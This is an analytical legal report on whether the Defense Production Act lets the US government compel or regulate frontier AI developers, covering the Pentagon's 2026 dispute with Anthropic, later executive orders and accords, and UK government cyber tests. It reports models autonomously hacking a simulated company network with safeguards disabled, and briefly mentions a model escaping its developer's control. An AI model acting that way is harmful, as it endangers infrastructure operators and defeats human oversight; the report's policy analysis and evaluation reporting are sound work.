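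Mehra made the fullest argument against the order in January 2025, objecting that it rested on vague worries about ethical development, transparency and bias, with no clear connection to national defense, and that AI was not in short supply. But those worries come from the order's opening sections, which set policy for the whole government. The reporting requirement in Section 4.2(a) has a stated purpose much closer to the Act's, so Mehra's first objection fits the order as a whole better than it fits that requirement.

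Mehra thought the Act could support an AI order that had a concrete connection to defense capabilities, focused on specific threats and served tangible defense needs. Mehra's examples include requiring developers to evaluate and train models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. Some of the red-team results that the bureau wanted, particularly on software flaws, would also help counter such attacks.

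### The revocation

Bullock had expected the rule to take effect in some form unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the order's instruction to require reports from AI developers.

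The Commerce Department seems never to have finalized the proposed rule. The policy database AGORA lists it as a proposal that never took effect. The government had already collected answers to the January 2024 survey, but the Act bars it from publishing them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense.

The revocation did not affect Section 705 or the 2012 order that delegates the President's power to collect information to the Commerce Department. The bureau could therefore survey AI developers again without a new executive order on AI, as long as it could connect its questions to the national defense.

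## What has the government asked of AI developers since 2025, and has it relied on the Act?

The government has asked a great deal of AI developers since President Trump revoked the 2023 order, but it does not appear to have used the Defense Production Act to get it. It came closest in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon turned to a procurement law that let it stop using the company's products. For later safety requests, the government has relied on voluntary agreements and, in one case, export controls.

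| Date | What the government wanted | Means |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic's models for "any lawful use" | Threat to invoke the Act |
| Early 2026 | No Anthropic models in Pentagon systems | Procurement law of 2018 |
| May 2026 | Access to new models before release | Voluntary agreements |
| May 2026 | Leading models on classified military networks | Agreements with eight companies |
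| June 2, 2026 | Up to 30 days' access before wider release | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 |
| June 12, 2026 | Limits on who could use two Anthropic models | Export controls |
| September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Voluntary accord |

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon at first accepted the contract's terms, which barred the use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, however, Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Under that language, developers could no longer prohibit uses that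 the law allowed.

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Hegseth warned that the government would otherwise use the Act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The next day, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) interpreted this as a threat to use Title I, the part of the Act that compels companies to accept orders. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief on Anthropic's side in court.

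The Pentagon had some practical grounds for concern. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit describes more than one occasion when restrictions built into Claude stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation then under way.

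Anthropic did not give way, and Hegseth seems to have let the deadline pass without issuing an order under the Act. Instead, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

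The designation that survived is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts. The agency head must first determine in writing that barring the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress defined supply-chain risk mostly as hostile tampering, such as sabotage, but the definition also covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

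Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing such a risk, partly because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. He also rejected the company's free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favors more regulation of AI.

When an agency uses the 2018 law to reject a product, the supplier loses a customer but can keep its restrictions. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, Anthropic might instead have had to keep the customer and give up the restrictions.

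### Priority, terms and retraining

Rozenshtein mainly argues that the strength of the government's case under the Act depends on what it demands. Hegseth could have wanted priority, different contract terms or a different model, and that case gets weaker in that order.

Priority would have required Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Agencies regularly use Title I this way, including for software and IT services, and nobody in the dispute contested that use. But priority would not have helped Hegseth, because the Pentagon would have received the same product with the same restrictions, only a little sooner.

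A demand for different terms would remove the contract's limits on how the military could use Claude, without changing the model or its weights. The government would therefore argue that it is demanding an existing product. Anthropic would argue that its usage limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them.

The Commerce Department's regulations help Anthropic somewhat. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But both exceptions apply only if the Commerce Department does not direct otherwise, so the Commerce Secretary, a member of the same cabinet, could have removed them.

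The government could also have avoided those exceptions by using its power to allocate services. Section 101(a) lets the President allocate them "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate, and removing a usage limit might count as setting a condition. Rozenshtein, who draws on Bullock's work on the 2024 rule, thinks this wording favors the government on contract terms, but Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk".

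There is little precedent for using the allocation power this way. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, has documented that presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, and he describes its broad wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". But the government's position has improved since February. Four days after Anthropic's deadline, the Office of Legal Counsel completed its opinion on the Sable pipeline, in which it interpreted the power to allocate services as a power to make a company produce.

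Retraining would mean requiring Anthropic to change Claude itself to remove the limits it learned in training. This looks much more like an order for a new product, and it is unclear whether Title I allows such orders. Baker says that agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not normally make, but argues that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

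The agencies' view has some support in the text, because Section 101(a) requires only that the President find a company "capable" of the work. The government ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which the company did not normally make, but General Motors did not contest the order, so no court had to decide whether it was valid.

Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they expect clear wording before accepting that Congress gave the executive a vast power. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. It is less of an obstacle to an ordinary priority order, because Congress plainly wrote the Act to let presidents direct industry. Rozenshtein expects the doctrine to matter more the further a demand moves from existing products.

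Government lawyers could reply that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, so the President could designate frontier AI as a critical technology and describe retraining as a service. That argument fits the Act's wording, but it would turn a definition into a power to redesign any product that used a designated technology.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted a power "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that gives no power to compel production, so the government would have a better case under the Defense Production Act. But a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its own design.

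Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if a developer's choices about what its model will and won't do count as expression. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some algorithmic selection of content, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Claude does not settle this, because losing a contract is different from having to make a product that expresses views the company rejects.

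The line between changing the contract terms and retraining the model may be less clear in practice. If restrictions inside Claude had already stopped government tasks, removing the contract clauses would not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted. It might then have had to demand retraining, for which it has the weakest legal case.

The threat still mattered despite this uncertainty. Refusing a Title I order is a crime, so a company in Anthropic's position would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Baker notes that having a power available can be "sufficient leverage" to get results without using it. The threat did not move Anthropic, but other developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too.

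OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies for its classified networks. With that many suppliers, the Pentagon had much less reason to compel a company that refused.

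### Why the definition was hardly in dispute

The argument over Claude was about what the government may compel, and the meaning of "national defense" played almost no part in it. The military was the customer and wanted the model for military work. Section 702 lists military production first, and supplying software for the armed forces to operate is at least directly related to it. By contrast, in 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security needed a five-step argument, including a forecast, to connect developers' safety reports with defense.

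The episode therefore weakens the claim that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. Rozenshtein thinks the 2023 reporting requirement had already made that claim harder for a company to defend, but adds that this doesn't make every demand lawful. The military connection also covers only what the military buys or needs. An order for Claude to help analyze intelligence would serve national defense, but it wouldn't make Anthropic's tests of its public chatbot part of national defense.

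Section 702's definition of national defense is also neutral about safeguards. In 2023 President Biden invoked national defense to learn how developers kept their models safe, and in 2026 Hegseth was ready to invoke it to remove limits a developer had imposed.

Section 104 has a safeguard against compelled work on chemical or biological warfare, but the Act has no similar safeguard for autonomous weapons or surveillance. A company that objects to working on either of those has to rely on the limits of the Act's power to compel, or on the Constitution. Rozenshtein would prefer that Congress write rules for military AI, which would have made the threat unnecessary.

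### Both a risk and essential?

Hegseth was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to use a law meant for products the country needs. Rozenshtein finds the two positions hard to reconcile. They are awkward together but not strictly contradictory, because the Pentagon could believe both that it needed a model as capable as Claude and that Anthropic's conditions made Claude unreliable. The D.C. Circuit accepted the reasoning about unreliability.

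The government would face greater difficulty if it both barred Claude from its own systems and issued an order for it. It would struggle to explain why the order was necessary to promote the national defense, although judges might still defer to the President on that point.

Rozenshtein also notes that Republicans had called President Biden's reporting requirement overreach, and that compulsion under Title I goes much further.

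Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected on February 25. Warren said Congress meant the Act for mobilizing industry, not as a way for the administration "to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The senators warned that using it as a weapon would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong Act.

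That consensus held at least in the House, where the Financial Services Committee later backed the renewal bill without a dissenting vote. The bill's stricter test for priority orders would offer only modest protection against another threat like Hegseth's, because the President would still judge whether an order was necessary.

### Executive Order 14409

The government also made separate requests about safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On May 5 the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing center access to new models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. President Trump was due to sign an order on the subject that month, but he withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it would slow American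 companies.

He signed a revised version on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for that decision while still developing a model. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

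The President did not cite the Defense Production Act or name any other statute as his authority. He relied on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and called the framework voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing AI models. An analysis on the legal site Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute authorizing it.

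Parts of the order would have fitted the Act's definition of national defense fairly well. One of the order's aims is to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, defend their computers. President Biden had cited infrastructure protection when he used the Act to demand test results, and President Trump could have done the same. But Trump had revoked Biden's order, and his party had spent a year attacking it, so a voluntary scheme was politically easier.

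He kept the option, because Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 of the order authorizes. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's under Section 705 of the Act.

The Congressional Research Service says the framework could have gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. Companies that join may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. The 2023 order required reports on some of the same subjects and covered more dangers, whereas the 2026 order focuses on hacking.

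Three days later the President issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This second requirement is close to the bureau's 2024 argument that a model's safety is part of its quality as a defense product, but the government is acting here as a careful buyer, which does not require the Act.

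### Licensing without a statute?

Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of the model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access.

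On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. In its view, the President sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public may use a model, without explicit authority from Congress. Companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

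The framework's secrecy supports this criticism. Officials finished it by August 1, as the order required, and then briefed companies, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covers was unclear. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model.

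The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but two cases are weak evidence of a system. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and the Center itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Export controls have a statutory basis, although Congress designed them to control what foreigners can obtain, not when Americans may use a product.

Just Security makes the opposite criticism, calling the order "scaffolding" for a mandatory review that the administration was unwilling to make binding. Both criticisms can be right, because informal pressure may strongly influence companies that fear retaliation but have little effect on others.

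A company also has less to challenge in a voluntary request than in an order under the Act. If the Commerce Department demanded test results under Section 705, the developer could ask a court whether the demand served national defense as Section 702 defines it. No legal definition limits what officials can ask a developer to do voluntarily, such as delay a release.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the President's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed on four layers of control for frontier models:

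- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

None of the passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mentions the Act or any other statute. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories left open turning its measures into laws or regulations later. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the President's adviser David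 Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord deals with many of the same dangers as the 2023 order, but under its four layers, the findings go to the company's own board instead of the Commerce Department. The government would learn of them only if the company or another law provided for it.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Section 708 of the Act, which protects approved voluntary agreements from antitrust suits, could have covered these meetings, and the President had used it for munitions makers in June. Rivals can usually discuss safety standards without much antitrust risk. They would need the protection more if they agreed to slow development together, an idea some industry leaders had raised before the summit.

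## Do frontier AI models fall within the definition?

Some uses of frontier AI models fall within the definition of national defense, but no model qualifies just because it is powerful. The government has to show that its use of a model, or its request to the developer, serves a purpose listed in Section 702. Baker (2021), a former military appeals judge, takes a similar view in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He concludes that the Act "applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI", but he describes AI as "a universal capacity" and says it is neither a defense function nor a weapon.

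Debates about the Act often run together four different situations:

- the armed forces buy a model
- a power or water utility runs a model inside its own operations, for instance to forecast demand or watch for intruders
- a developer sells the public a model that someone could use to attack a utility
- a developer keeps a model inside its laboratory

A model can be in several of these situations at once, but a legal basis for one does not carry over to the others. The table shows how well each argument works in each situation.

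| Argument | Armed forces buy it | Utility runs it | Public can buy it | Developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military production | Yes | Only if a military site depends on the utility | No, though officials may study the developer's capacity | No, though officials may study the developer's capacity |
| Homeland security | For counterterrorism work | For defense against terrorists | Partly, if it could help terrorists | Partly, if terrorists could steal it |
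| Emergency preparedness | For disaster relief | Yes, for backup plans and repairs | Partly, for information that planners use | Weakly |
| Infrastructure protection | When the military uses it to defend infrastructure | Yes, if the systems are vital nationally | For information and access that help defenders; doubtful for limits on sale | For early warning to defenders |
| Directly related activity | Yes | For power, but not for water | Seldom | Only if tied to a military model |
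| Critical technology designation | Adds no purpose | Adds no purpose | Adds no purpose | Adds no purpose |

### Military production

The government needs little evidence to defend an order for a model that the armed forces will use. It has the contract and the defense secretary's written determination, and agencies already place priority orders for software. The Act's definition of "critical component" also includes systems essential to operating weapons, which could include a model that guides a drone. Even Mehra, who thinks the 2023 executive order went too far, accepts that the government could use the Act to fund AI tools for battlefield decisions.

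A chatbot for the public is not military production, even if soldiers use it at home. But its developer may belong to the domestic industrial base as a likely future supplier. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security could only forecast that the military and its suppliers would use general-purpose models. Eight AI companies have since agreed to supply classified military networks, so the forecast has largely come true for them. Officials could reasonably study how much these companies can supply and how reliable their models are.

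This argument also covers models still in the laboratory, because they are likely to become the next products the military buys. It is weaker for a company that has never dealt with the government and makes something specialized, such as a model for composing music. For any developer, it supports only questions relevant to supply.

A utility's AI model would qualify as military only through the utility's customers. Most utilities have no military customer that depends on them alone, but if a naval shipyard depended on one power company, a program to keep the shipyard running might include that company's software.

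### Homeland security

The definition of homeland security includes efforts "to prevent terrorist attacks". Prevention usually means dealing with attackers and their tools, so this phrase fits concerns about AI misuse fairly well. Congress also declared in Section 2 that the government should use the Act "to reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorist attacks". According to a 2011 government report that Baker quotes, agencies have used priority orders to support the Terrorist Screening Center, which identifies suspects rather than guarding particular targets.

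A program to find out whether a public model would help terrorists make a biological weapon could therefore count as homeland security. Officials would need some evidence that the model offers real help beyond textbooks and internet searches, and that terrorists could get past the developer's safeguards.

The concern is plausible. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it had first published its framework for dangerous capabilities in December 2023, well before models approached their current biological, chemical and hacking abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems in areas including chemistry and biology. A developer's general statement doesn't show how much a model would help a particular group, but it is a good reason for officials to ask.

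The main objection is that terrorists are only some of the people who might misuse a model. Criminals break into companies for ransom, and foreign governments do it to spy or to prepare for war. A demand based on terrorism should therefore cover only what terrorists might do, a limit that suits questions about biological weapons better than questions about hacking in general.

Terrorists could use an unreleased model only if they stole it or had an insider's help, so officials would have a better case for asking how the developer protects the weights than for asking which requests the model refuses. When the military or a utility uses a model, homeland security is relevant only if the work concerns terrorism, such as searching intelligence reports for signs of a plot.

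### Emergency preparedness

Under guidance from the interagency Defense Production Act Committee, priority orders and allocations can address "acts of terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics, and catastrophic disasters", according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI. The memo adds that, if the literature on AI risk is right, frontier models may soon pose risks related to all four.

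An epidemic that someone started with a model's help would clearly be a man-caused hazard under title VI of the Stafford Act. It is less clear whether a demand on the developer would count as preparing for that hazard. Title VI deals mostly with the effects of a disaster on civilians, through warnings, stockpiles, medical care and repairs. Test results could help with some of this. If they showed that models had become much better at helping people produce a certain pathogen, for example, health officials might store more of the treatment for it. But requiring the developer to change the model so that the epidemic never happens looks more like prevention, which title VI covers less clearly.

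Officials would also need a title VI program that used the information. The committee's guidance does not remove that requirement, because it gives only the agencies' view of the Act.

Emergency preparedness is a much better fit for a model that a utility uses. If a power company relied on a model to restore service after storms, planning to keep the model available, or to work without it, would be ordinary emergency preparation.

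For a model in the laboratory, the hazard would have to be something like theft or escape from its developer's control. Developers do treat internal use as risky. OpenAI, for example, can block internal use of a model until it passes an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as intended. The government would still have to show that an accident could threaten civilians, and that it was planning for one.

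### A model inside a utility

Infrastructure protection is the strongest argument for covering a model that a utility relies on. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure covers computer systems. The Senate committee that handled the 2003 amendment drew partly on the work of a presidential commission, which had counted software and computing equipment as part of the country's critical information infrastructure.

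Whether the model is itself critical infrastructure depends on what would happen without it. If engineers could switch to a rival model the same day, or run the grid by older methods, losing the model would cause little harm. The model might qualify if grid operators came to depend on it to balance supply and demand. A chatbot that answers questions about bills would not qualify in either case.

The government can often avoid this question, because a priority order only has to promote the protection of infrastructure. Suppose a regional grid operator lost access to its AI model during a cyberattack. An order that put the operator ahead of the developer's other customers would promote the grid's protection, just as an order for spare transformers would.

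The Secretary of Homeland Security would probably have to make the written determination for such an order. President Trump adjusted some of the Act's delegations in March 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026), but the statute's definition of national defense did not change.

The administration already treats frontier models as tools for protecting infrastructure. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the June 2026 executive order requires the Department of Homeland Security to give local utilities and similar operators easier access to cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Such a program would fit the Act's definition of national defense.

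One small water company is not "so vital to the United States" that its failure would debilitate the country, but a program can protect hundreds of them, and an attack on many at once could have national effects.

The more ambitious claim is that the leading models are critical infrastructure wherever they run. Mehra rejects this argument as applied to model weights, because the Act deals with supply constraints and tangible needs, and AI is not in short supply. Mehra notes that the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the 2023 order.

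But the definition depends on how much harm the loss of a system would do, not on whether the system is in short supply. Electricity is plentiful on most days, and the grid is still critical infrastructure. A better objection is that if a model disappeared, most of its customers could switch to a competitor. Replacing a large cloud data center might be much harder for them, so data centers will probably meet the definition before any single model does.

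### What the hacking tests of 2026 found

The most disputed case is a model sold to the public that someone could use to attack a utility. The evidence on hacking has become much stronger since January 2025, when Mehra objected that such dangers were speculative.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reported the results of its hardest test yet. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no planted way in.

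Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main numbers:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. The low cost matters as much as the success rate, because an attacker who pays a few hundred dollars per attempt can try many targets, including small utilities that would not have been worth a skilled hacker's time.

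The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so it warned that the results do not reflect public use. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

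Zero Energy was also a company network, whereas a utility runs physical equipment such as pumps and turbines through industrial control systems. AISI has a separate test network for those systems, called Cooling Tower. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not finish it, although AISI noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary office systems, not the industrial ones. AISI reported that a later version completed it.

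OpenAI similarly rated its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for hacking. It uses that rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. AISI thought its own results supported the rating for both Astra models.

This answers the complaint that the danger is speculative, but it does not show that someone using the public version could shut down a water company. That depends mostly on how well the developer's safeguards and the utility's defenses work.

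### Is a threat to infrastructure part of protecting it?

Strong evidence that a product threatens infrastructure shows that the infrastructure needs protection, but not that everything the government does to the product's maker counts as protection under the Act.

The case for a broad reading starts with the ordinary meaning of "protection". Police who arrest a bomber on the way to a power station are protecting the station. Congress did not limit the means of protection and chose a phrase broad enough to cover computer systems. The LawAI memo calls the common arguments against the 2023 reporting requirement "legally dubious", including the argument that the Act concerns production and not restriction. But it acknowledges that such an aggressive use of Section 705 in peacetime was historically unusual.

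The narrow reading relies on Congress's pairing of "protection" with "restoration", which suggests work on the infrastructure itself. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that the Act's powers "are supposed to be directly tied to national defense". That is stricter than Section 101(a), which requires only that an order promote the national defense, but it reflects a real concern about how broadly the phrase could be read.

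Many other products can be used to damage infrastructure. A truck can ram a substation, a rifle can disable a transformer, bomb makers have used fertilizer, and hackers need laptops. If the ability to damage infrastructure were enough to bring a product within the definition, the government could use the Act to direct the makers of all these things, and the list in Section 702 would hardly limit the government's power.

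One possible limit is the scale of the harm. A single truck or rifle could rarely debilitate the country, while a model that can attack many networks cheaply might. But a test based on scale alone would cover too much, including popular operating systems, since criminals could exploit a flaw in one to attack thousands of utilities, and mobile phone networks, which carry the messages of anyone planning an attack.

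A better limit is to ask whether the government's action would help someone defend particular systems.

| Product | Could it cause national harm? | What could its maker give defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | Very rarely | Little, except vehicles for repair crews |
| Rifle | Rarely | Almost nothing |
| Fertilizer | Rarely | Reports of thefts or suspicious purchases |
| Software for testing network security | Possibly | Details of flaws it finds, and the software itself |
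| Frontier model | Possibly | Test results, details of flaws it finds, and the model itself |

Under this test, a model is not part of protecting infrastructure just because it is a possible threat, but some demands on its developer would qualify because they help defenders. After AISI published its results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience. A US agency could use similar results to warn utilities, which would be protection in a fairly ordinary sense. An order giving utilities early access to a model so that they could find and fix their own flaws would be too.

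Mehra similarly argues that a president must show a clear "nexus", or connection, between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it, relying on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a D.C. Circuit case about a Clinton order on federal contractors. By that standard, the government would need to show more than that reducing AI misuse might help the United States against its adversaries. The case concerned a different law, but a court might well apply the same approach to the Defense Production Act.

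Limits on who may buy a model or what it will answer fit the test less well. Such limits might prevent attacks, but they don't give a utility anything to defend itself with. If preventing attacks were enough to meet the test, officials could also decide who may buy fertilizer or laptops.

Congress has usually passed specific laws when it wanted that kind of control. After the 2001 anthrax letters, a 2002 law let health and agriculture officials regulate who may possess, use and transfer dangerous pathogens. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons design. It seems unlikely that Congress meant to give the President similar control over every other dangerous product when it added a short phrase about infrastructure in 2003. Laws often overlap, though, so these examples are evidence of what Congress meant but don't rule out a broader reading.

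The argument about helping defenders also covers unreleased models. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it. The model's hacking ability therefore existed before the public could buy it. A warning at that stage would give utilities more time to prepare than one after release. But the evidence of danger is weaker for unreleased models, because an outsider would have to steal the model to use it, and the developer might never release it.

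### "Any directly related activity"

The government could also argue that building frontier models is "directly related" to a listed purpose because the military uses them. That argument works for activities closely tied to a particular military model, such as testing it, securing its weights and training people to use it. If the developer sells the public a version based on the same weights, protecting those weights would also protect the military model.

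The argument does not work for AI development in general. The armed forces use office furniture, weather forecasts and electricity, but that does not make the rest of their suppliers' business national defense. To apply the phrase to a chatbot for the public, the government would need evidence that the chatbot itself contributes to a listed program, for instance that the developer uses the public's conversations to improve a military version. Even then, only that part of the business would be directly related.

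The phrase covers a model that helps run a power station, whether or not the station is vital to the country, because the model is directly related to energy production, which Congress listed. Water supply isn't on the list, and the phrase doesn't broaden the sentence that covers infrastructure, so a water company's model would have to qualify as part of infrastructure protection or emergency preparedness.

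Whether a model in the laboratory falls within the definition depends on what the developer plans to do with it. Work on a model intended for a military contract would qualify, but using a model to speed up the company's own research would not unless that research had a military customer.

### Designation as a critical technology

The President could try to avoid these distinctions by designating frontier AI as a critical technology. A court would probably defer to his judgment that the technology was essential to the national defense. He could easily find evidence for that judgment, since the Pentagon now uses the leading models widely.

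However, a designation would not make it a national defense activity to sell a chatbot or keep a model in a laboratory, so the government would still need a listed purpose for each order.

Besides allowing Title III support, a designation would bring the technology under Section 107, which requires the President to ensure that "critical technology items" are available from reliable sources to meet defense requirements. These items are materials that employ, use or derive from a critical technology. The President can meet this requirement by buying only from reliable sources, stockpiling critical components or developing substitutes. These tools help the government obtain technology but don't let it control how other people use it.

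President Biden identified AI as a critical technology in Executive Order 14083, according to LawAI, but the order concerned the government's review of foreign takeovers. That review has its own legal test, so the order does not settle whether AI is essential to the national defense under Section 702.

### Is a model a material, a service or neither?

Whether a frontier model falls within the definition depends mostly on how the customer gets it. A developer can install the model's weights, which are a computer file, on the customer's own machines, such as those on a classified network. That looks like supplying a product, which the Act counts as a material, although most of the examples in its definition are physical goods. A court could go either way, though it would be odd if the military could order a printed manual under the Act but not the software it describes.

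More often, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, and customers send requests to it. This is a service in the everyday sense, but the Act defines services more narrowly, as work tied to things such as critical technology items or national defense programs. Running a model for the Army or for a program to protect the grid would qualify, but answering a student's homework questions normally would not.

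A critical technology designation could change that last answer. If the model counted as a critical technology item, running it for anyone might be a service needed for its "use", and the government could try to allocate that service. The government would still have to show that the allocation promoted the national defense, so the student's homework would matter only if the government wanted the computing capacity for something on the list.

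A model that nobody outside the laboratory uses is probably neither a product nor a service yet. It is closer to the company's private technical information. The government could argue that further work on the model is "development" of a critical technology item, which the definition of services includes, but the argument would succeed only if the President had designated the technology and a court accepted that software can be a material.

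This classification matters most for allocation, which covers only materials, services and facilities, and for Title III. Priority orders don't depend on it. Neither does Section 705, which lets the President demand information from "any person", so a developer could not refuse to answer questions about a model by arguing that the model is neither a material nor a service.

The government could sometimes avoid this problem even for allocation. The Act's definition of "facilities" covers nearly all buildings and the services connected with using them, so officials could allocate a data center's computing capacity to a defense program without deciding how to classify the model. Baker and LawAI both suggest a similar use of Title I to give the government priority for cloud computing during a crisis.

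## Does governing developers' safety practices fit a law about industrial capacity?

Only some regulation of developers' safety practices fits the Act. Even if a court agrees that the government's program for a frontier model falls within Section 702, and so has a national defense purpose, the President must still act through the powers Congress gave him. Congress designed those powers mainly to get goods and services to whoever needs them for defense. They suit a demand for a developer's test results fairly well, but they are a poor fit for an order to hold back a new model, because that order doesn't provide anyone with more goods or services.

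### The argument from the Act's purpose

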